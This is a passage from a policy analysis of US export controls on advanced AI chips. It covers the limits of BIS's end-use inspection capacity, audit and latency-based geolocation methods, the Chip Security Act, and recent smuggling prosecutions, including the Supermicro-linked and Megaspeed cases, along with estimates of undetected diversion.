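| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but these are the amounts the administration asked for, not what Congress has granted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS made 54 of them before deciding on a license and the other 1,786 after a shipment. Officers based abroad made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620.

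Only 11 of these officers were in place in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned to them, according to a legislative text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). If the number stayed at 11 all year, each officer made about 147 visits. In a working year of 220 days, that leaves a day and a half per visit, including travel and the written report. That is enough time to confirm that a company exists and look at some of its equipment, but not to check serial numbers in a hall with 2,000 servers.

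The annual report does not give the number of foreign data centers that hold controlled chips, or break down its total for end-use checks by product. Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects give some idea of the scale, though some may be unfinished or may never hold controlled chips. Visiting each once a year would take 6% of BIS's checks worldwide, and visiting each quarterly would take 25%. If 1,000 data centers outside the United States held such chips (a hypothetical number), visiting each twice a year would take more checks than BIS now makes for all products combined.

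BIS has not worked out how many visits it needs. It rejected the auditors' recommendation to assess this, arguing that staff would rush their checks to meet a fixed number. In 2025 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS also had no long-term workforce plan. The extra officers would help, but it is hard to say whether 65 would be enough.

### Reports, audits and serial numbers

Sellers can provide some of the information that officers lack. Under the exemption for American companies, BIS requires sales reports from exporters and from anyone who re-exports the chips or transfers them within a country, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS should be able to learn from these reports where large numbers of chips went, which helps it choose sites to visit. But even an accurate report of a delivery doesn't show whether the chips are still there a month later.

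An independent auditor can stay at a site longer than a BIS officer, but needs the buyer's inventory, a plan of the building and permission to open the racks. The buyer often pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to be lenient. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a bill now before Congress calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, although nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. A buyer that knows the date can move servers in or out beforehand.

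Serial numbers make it harder to pass off one server as another. Suppose the seller delivered 16,000 chips and sends the auditor their serial numbers. The buyer's list matches 15,940 of them, and repair records explain another 40, which leaves 20 missing. The list also contains serial numbers for 300 chips that the seller never shipped to that site. These may be more worrying than the 20 missing chips, because another buyer must have received them first.

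The obvious way for a buyer to cheat is to copy the seller's delivery list and send it back. The auditor therefore has to choose serial numbers at random and inspect those chips in person. Somebody could also move the labels to other machines, so it is safer to have the chip identify itself electronically. A chip with a secret key inside can sign a random message, which proves that the chip is switched on and connected, but not where it is.

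### Finding a chip by the time it takes to reply

The delay before the reply can provide the missing information. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the random message and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick answer must come from nearby:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

In optical fiber, light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer 8 milliseconds after sending a query, the chip can be at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometers away. A smuggler with a perfect radio link, which is faster than fiber, could have the chip up to 1,200 kilometers away, still well short of Hainan.

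A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because the chip might be in China or on a congested network in Kuala Lumpur. Honest buyers can therefore look suspicious, but a smuggler cannot make a distant chip answer faster than the speed of light allows.

In 2025 IFP argued that this method could identify a chip's country without extra hardware and would resist attempts to fake a location. Tang and Tran report that early demonstrations were accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not always enough near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 125 miles from China.

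The method also depends on the key staying secret. If someone copied it out of the chip, an ordinary computer near the landmark could respond in the chip's place while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A smuggler can also disconnect the chips from the internet, although BIS would notice that they had stopped responding.

#### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia has developed software that can show the country where a chip is running. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that it appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which would exclude the H200s that BIS has approved for China. Nvidia says the software does not let the company disable a chip.

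In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed compulsory tracking as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The basic idea is clearly feasible, since Nvidia already has location software, but it is less clear whether the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

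#### Security and trust

Foreign customers may object to American software that reports from inside their data centers. A bank or a ministry would want to know what else the software sends, who can change it, and whether hackers could break in through it. Tang and Tran warn that tighter conditions on chips raise counterintelligence concerns and can lead countries to rely on their own computing power.

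The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the method protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. The timed message reveals very little, but the customer still has to trust the rest of the software, which it may not be able to inspect. The Fund also argues that the US could safely approve more exports if it knew where the chips were.

Location reports seem most useful for deciding where to send officers. Suppose that, out of a million chips that have not been diverted, 1% don't respond on a given day because of repairs or bad connections. That would produce 10,000 alarms, too many to investigate one by one. But if 800 chips at one site stop responding within a week, an officer has good reason to visit. Tang and Tran's working group similarly saw a rough location signal as a way to narrow BIS's search.

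BIS could also reward buyers for accepting these reports. IFP proposed easier export terms for chips that can report their location. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included a version of this by requiring national validated end users to have chips with location verification.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require protection against diversion for exported chips. Its supporters introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. The bill was not yet law on December 8, 2026.

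Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill, which includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The latter two would also restrict exports of chips or the machines that make them. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the package within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

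The version the House committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose audits instead of a device inside the chip. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, so the act could take effect without any chip reporting its location. The requirement would apply to chips that move after it begins, so servers already abroad would probably be exempt unless they changed hands. At Nvidia's current sales rate, many more chips could go abroad during a year's delay.

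An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), had an option that would suit hyperscalers. It would have let a company headquartered in the United States periodically certify that it had accounted for all its chips, if the Commerce Secretary decided that the company kept them under continuous and secure control. A Malaysian cloud company would have needed audits, location reports or another approved method.

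A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports. A technician who helped pack the servers, for example, may know more than any inspector who arrives later. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), but it still needed House approval.

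### One hyperscaler or fifty small clouds

Suppose a hyperscaler has ten foreign sites with 10,000 servers each, and fifty small cloud companies have one site each with 2,000 servers. Both groups have 100,000 servers. Officials want a 95% chance of noticing if 100 servers are missing from any one site, and they check servers at random:

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(servers checked)

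At a large site, 100 servers are 1% of the total, so officials need to check about 300. At a small site, they are 5%, so 60 checks are enough. Ten large sites therefore require about 3,000 checks, as do fifty small ones. The hyperscaler's advantage is that officials spend less time on records, travel and arrangements. The table assumes three days for each company's records, two days for travel and arrangements at each site, and 100 servers checked per day.

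| Days of work | One hyperscaler, ten sites | Fifty small clouds, one site each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company records | 3 | 150 |
| Travel and arrangements | 20 | 100 |
| Checking servers | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **53** | **280** |

Visiting the hyperscaler takes about a fifth as long as visiting the small clouds. If 25 officers each work 220 days a year, they have 5,500 working days in total. One round of visits would take 1% of that time for the hyperscaler and 5% for the small clouds. The officers could manage both once a year, but visiting 500 small clouds would take half of their time, leaving only half for all other goods.

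Geography could narrow the difference. If the fifty small clouds were all near Johor, travel might take half a day per site, which would reduce their total to 205 days. The hyperscaler's ten sites could be in ten countries, and officials would then need ten governments to cooperate. A hyperscaler may also move servers between its own sites for ordinary reasons, which would make more of them falsely appear to be missing.

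Location software adds to the hyperscaler's advantage because one company can install it at all ten sites, while the small clouds have to make fifty separate decisions. The hyperscaler's staff can also count all its servers, and officials can then check a sample of the results. Officials could not rely on such a count from a one-year-old company with an unknown owner.

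## What the diversion cases show

By November 16, 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). The two departments valued the goods at billions of dollars but did not list the investigations. Five cases the Justice Department has announced since August 2025 involve 15 people and one company, so they probably make up most of the official count.

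A Texas businessman and his company have pleaded guilty, and a broker in the New York case has signed a plea agreement. The rest of what follows is mainly prosecutors' allegations.

| Case | Buyer | Route | Alleged value | Check that failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | ALX Solutions, a small exporter | United States to Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | At least 21 shipments went to freight companies | Export and business records |
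| Florida, November 2025 | Janford Realtor, a front company | United States to Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s, plus two shipments that officers stopped | The supplier allegedly took part | Not disclosed |
| Texas, December 2025 | Hao Global, and straw purchasers | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | At least $160 million, including attempts | False statements about the customer and the goods | Not disclosed |
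| New York, March 2026 | A company in Southeast Asia | United States to Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Executives of the server maker allegedly deceived its compliance team | Not disclosed |
| Georgia, March 2026 | Two companies in Thailand, in name | United States to Thailand | A $170 million order and a later one, neither completed | None in the first order, which the checks stopped | Not disclosed, but two companies had questioned the buyer |

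None of these buyers is a hyperscaler, but not all of them were small. The buyer in the New York case spent about $2.4 billion, four times as much as one of the invented Malaysian company's $600 million orders.

### Chips bought inside the United States

In the California, Florida and Texas cases, American companies allegedly sent the chips abroad. Their suppliers needed no license to sell them chips for delivery in the United States and, unless something looked wrong, had little reason to ask where the chips would end up.

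ALX Solutions shipped goods from its office near Los Angeles to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. These companies never paid for the goods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The money came from Hong Kong and mainland China. Either fact alone might be innocent, but together they are hard to explain. Export records showed who received the goods and bank records showed who paid, but the exports allegedly went on for almost three years before anyone acted on the combined evidence.

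The Florida case shows that a dishonest distributor's checks on buyers are worth little. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), an Alabama electronics company whose owner is one of the four defendants supplied Janford Realtor with chips for illegal export. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes the company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia relies on such distributors to vet buyers it doesn't deal with directly.

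Janford's completed exports were small. The 400 A100s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 2 million, and a foreign data center can now rent six times that much computing power to Chinese companies without a license. Officers stopped the later shipments, which included 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips.

The Texas case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, was much larger. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. At $30,000 per chip, that comes to about 5,300. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth.

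Prosecutors charged two more men in the Texas investigation: the owner of a New York company and the head of a Virginia company with a parent in Beijing. The New York defendant's associates allegedly obtained chips through straw purchasers, who told sellers the chips were for American customers or for countries where exports needed no license. Workers then relabeled the chips in American warehouses, and the export papers described them as generic computer parts. Sellers and customs officers therefore each received a false story, and neither had the information to disprove the story told to the other.

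All three cases involved money from China or Hong Kong. ALX received $1 million in one payment, the Florida defendants more than $3.89 million in total, and Hsu and Hao Global more than $50 million. BIS's red flags for chip sellers don't cover payments, but adding one that does might not have helped the original sellers. The Chinese money went to the exporters, so a seller would have seen an ordinary payment from an American company. The exporters' banks were in a better position to notice where the money came from.

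The November 2026 rule would have made some of these shipments harder. Sending advanced chips to a freight forwarder in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand now requires a license unless the recipient or end user is American. But exporters who call their chips generic parts won't apply for one, so the rule mainly affects those who describe their goods truthfully. It also doesn't cover sales inside the United States.

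### An order that two companies questioned

The Georgia case is the only one of the five in which the checks clearly stopped the sale. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English, an Atlanta man who said he represented a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that required a license for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China and, in January 2024, paid more than $20 million toward the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

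When the hardware company scheduled a compliance review, English asked it to copy two associates on the emails. The company replied that one associate's firm was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the list. The chip maker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand but couldn't, and the sale fell through despite the certificate and the money.

In these simple checks, somebody read the names on an email and somebody else tried to confirm that a customer existed. The size of the order is probably what helped, since a 750-server purchase by an unfamiliar company justifies a second review by the chip maker, while a 5-server purchase may not. This supports part of the argument about concentrated demand.

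After the refusal, English allegedly tried in April 2024 to order another 500 servers from the same company, this time for a different Thai firm. That order failed too, though prosecutors do not explain why. They filed criminal complaints against English and the two associates in March 2026.

It is unclear from the announcement whether either company reported the orders to BIS, and neither had a general duty to. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports Nvidia's statement that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. If this case was one of them, a voluntary report helped the investigation.

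### Replica servers in a rented warehouse

The New York case involves the most money and the most serious failure. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and was a board member and senior vice president when prosecutors charged him. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes what the three allegedly did but does not name Supermicro.

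Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The buyer's executives and the defendants prepared false records so that Supermicro's compliance team would approve the sales.

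The company's purchases in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion, a figure newspapers often give as the size of this smuggling scheme. The only amount prosecutors specifically describe as diverted is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, so the total diverted is probably well above $510 million.

Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025. The defendants allegedly prepared by filling the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They later moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of these replicas for a visit by the Commerce Department. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker, who is not one of the three defendants, doing this. An auditor who counted boxes and copied down serial numbers could have found nothing wrong.

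An electronic check would have been harder to pass, because a replica has no chip inside to sign a message. The auditors could also have asked why so many servers were in storage during a shortage of AI chips. At $300,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which would need 83 megawatts to run, before cooling. If the buyer had installed them, it would have had a very large electricity bill, which the utility could have confirmed.

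More seriously, one of the seller's founders was allegedly among the people vouching for the customer. A compliance officer can reject a doubtful certificate from a stranger in Thailand more easily than one that a board member supports. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, concludes that industry cannot police itself. The New York case is good evidence for that, at least where the seller's own executives profit from the sale. The Georgia case is evidence against it, since private companies' checks stopped a $170 million order.

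Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Sun also pleaded not guilty at first, then signed a plea agreement in September 2026. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Gerut reported that the company was conducting an internal investigation and had received two subpoenas from the Securities and Exchange Commission, one related to a 2024 inquiry.

Nvidia told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company gives no service or support for diverted systems. That may make such servers worth less to a Chinese buyer, but people still allegedly paid for half a billion dollars' worth in about three weeks.

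### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean data center company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). It resembles a neocloud more than a reseller. Its case shows how long a suspicious customer can stay in business while the government investigates.

The dispute over Megaspeed includes who runs it. In the December 2026 indictment, prosecutors refer to an executive as "Owner-1." *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that this executive's career matches Alice Huang's. Owner-1 stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but allegedly kept a leadership role. The Commerce and Justice Departments call Huang the company's CEO when describing their June 2025 interview with her. A seller that checked only the listed directors could therefore have missed the person in charge.

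At the time, a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could in practice buy advanced chips for a data center in Southeast Asia without a license. Her role matters because a sale to Megaspeed was a problem only if somebody in China controlled the company or the chips were going to China.

#### From the first suspicion to the visit

BIS opened its inquiry in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for possible chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments did not give the result of the visit in their joint statement.

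Nvidia acted fairly quickly once BIS asked for the records. But BIS had been suspicious for at least four months by then, and possibly for more than a year. It may have had good reasons to keep the inquiry quiet, since a warning to the seller can easily reach the buyer, but honest suppliers go on selling to the buyer when they don't know about the suspicions.

Prosecutors date one of the largest alleged deals to this period. In April 2025, according to Farrell, Liaw thanked a Chinese electronics executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, for "bringing big business." Liaw then allegedly told a broker to have a Japanese front company buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed. At $300,000 each, 1,000 servers would cost $300 million.

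A "no sell" list could not have caught this order, even if Megaspeed had already been on it, because the named buyer was the Japanese company. Japan is also a close ally and not one of the five countries that BIS has since singled out for a raised risk of diversion, so a smuggler avoiding those countries may still be able to use this route.

#### The charges

The December 8 indictment added Shao to the New York case. Prosecutors allege that he financed the servers and arranged their shipment to China, and that the diversion was partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They also allege that he hid the real customers behind companies he owned, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea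 Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

With the charges against Shao, Liaw and Chang, US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, apparently for the first time, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. The charges came 18 months after BIS agents visited the company. Prosecutors are investigating Alice Huang's alleged involvement but have not charged her, and Megaspeed is not a defendant. Shao and Chang are fugitives, and Shao faces three conspiracy counts with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, according to Scribner (2026) in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*.

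Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia of taking part. The company said in response to the indictment that it was cooperating with the government. Farrell's report includes no reply from Megaspeed.

#### The seller's chief executive

The Megaspeed case suggests that a large buyer can still be hard to vet. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, The New York Times reported in October 2025. U.S. officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls, and Singapore police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted. Concentrating sales among a few large buyers gives regulators fewer companies to check, but they still need to know who owns each buyer, where the chips are and who uses them.

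The relationship matters because someone at Nvidia had to decide whether to keep selling to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the relationship continued after Nvidia had stopped those sales and after he learned that Singaporean authorities had detained Alice Huang. Fortune also reported his explanation that Megaspeed was listed as "no sell" because it would not open some boxes. If that is accurate, Nvidia's staff responded correctly to a refused inspection, regardless of the relationship.

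Nobody has shown that the relationship affected a sale, but it is still a conflict of interest, and a company should not leave the chief executive's subordinates to manage it. A compliance officer who thinks the boss is close to a customer may hesitate to ask that customer an awkward question, and no outsider would see the hesitation. The board or an outside auditor should instead decide whether to sell to any customer with personal ties to a senior executive. The same remedy would suit the New York case, where the alleged tie was commercial.

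Jensen Huang also told the senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer." That is a fair description of the supply chain, and the Japanese front company is a good example. A check on the direct buyer would therefore miss the company diverting the chips.

### How much smuggling there is

The prosecutions establish only a minimum amount of smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That wide range reflects how little outsiders can observe. In their November 2026 statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments counted defendants but did not estimate how many chips had reached China.

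A rough count of the chips in the cases is possible with the prices assumed earlier, $30,000 for a chip and $300,000 for a server with eight of them:

| Case | Calculation | Chips |
|---|---|---:|
| Florida, completed exports | Stated by prosecutors | 400 |
| Texas, including attempts | $160 million ÷ $30,000 | 5,300 |
| New York, late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million ÷ $300,000 × 8 | 13,600 |
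| **Total** | | **19,300** |

If the Southeast Asian company had sent everything it bought to China, the New York figure would be about 66,700 chips and the total about 72,400. The total leaves out California, for which prosecutors gave no exact value. It also leaves out the servers that the Japanese company allegedly bought for Megaspeed, which would add at least 8,000 chips if all of them went to China and none are already counted in the other figures. Newer servers cost more, so the real number of chips could also be lower.

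So all these cases, which cover several years, contain about 14% as many chips as the 2025 estimate's median for 2024 alone, or about half as many on the least favorable reading. To get from the known cases to the total, one would need to know what share of the smuggled chips investigators find:

total smuggled = chips in known cases ÷ share detected

The known cases involve 19,300 chips. The total is 38,600 if investigators find half of all smuggled chips, 193,000 if they find a tenth, and 386,000 if they find a twentieth. Nobody knows which is closest. More prosecutions would not settle the question, because the number of cases rises both when smuggling increases and when BIS hires more agents.

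### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and resellers

Brokers, exporters and front companies appear in all five cases. Outsiders found it hard to verify the owners or operations of the two data center companies or supposed end users with the largest alleged purchases, Megaspeed and the unnamed company in Southeast Asia. Neither the hyperscalers nor well-documented neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius appear in the announcements.

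The sample therefore does not support a simple division between large and small buyers. The Southeast Asian company's purchases were worth several times the stated value of the other four cases combined. A seller that focused on its biggest accounts would have looked at this one. The company lacked evidence that outsiders could check, such as audited accounts, paying customers and a building that used as much electricity as its servers needed.

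The absence of hyperscalers could mean that they rarely divert chips, or that investigators rarely catch them when they do. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose hyperscalers bought 55% of the chips in the period and that diversion occurred in proportion to sales. If investigators detect a hyperscaler's diversion d times as often as anyone else's, the share of detected cases that involve a hyperscaler is:

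h = 0.55d ÷ (0.55d + 0.45)

The chance that none of five separate cases involves one is then (1 − h)^5.

| How often investigators detect diversion at a hyperscaler, compared with other buyers | Chance of no hyperscaler in five cases |
|---|---:|
| Equally often (d = 1) | 2% |
| Half as often (d = 0.5) | 9% |
| A tenth as often (d = 0.1) | 56% |

If diversion is about as likely to be detected at a hyperscaler as at other buyers, five cases without a hyperscaler are strong evidence that hyperscalers divert less than their share. They are almost no evidence if detection is ten times less likely at a hyperscaler. Equal detection seems a reasonable assumption for the kind of diversion in the New York case, since a hyperscaler's customers and its utility would notice if thousands of servers went missing. For a dishonest employee who sells a few dozen chips, detection at a hyperscaler may be closer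 to ten times less likely.

Large, established companies do break export rules. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Gerut. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the same multiple used to set the maximum civil penalty. In July 2025 the chip design software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million after admitting that employees had transferred controlled technology to a Chinese university. Neither case involves AI chips or a cloud operator, but both companies broke the rules despite having many lawyers and a reputation to protect.

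The cases also leave out chips that hyperscalers rented to restricted companies, a practice that was generally lawful for most of the period. A Chinese company renting from an American cloud provider would not appear in the official count, however much computing power it used.

Other gaps arise because prosecutors can most easily build a case when a defendant, a bank account or a warehouse is in the United States. Most of the defendants in these cases lived there. A scheme in which a Taiwanese server maker sells to a Malaysian company that resells to a Chinese one may break American law without involving anyone American police can arrest. The sample therefore probably contains too many American exporters and too few foreign resellers.

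Investigations are also slow. David Rybicki, a K&L Gates lawyer who works on such cases, told Gerut that most take years to develop and that current investigations may not lead to charges for several more. The alleged shipments in these cases had all taken place by November 2025, when hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center sales was near its peak. Since then, revenue from other customers has roughly tripled, and BIS has started requiring licenses for three of the countries on the smugglers' routes. Prosecutors may not announce the first cases involving this larger and less familiar group of buyers until 2028 or later.
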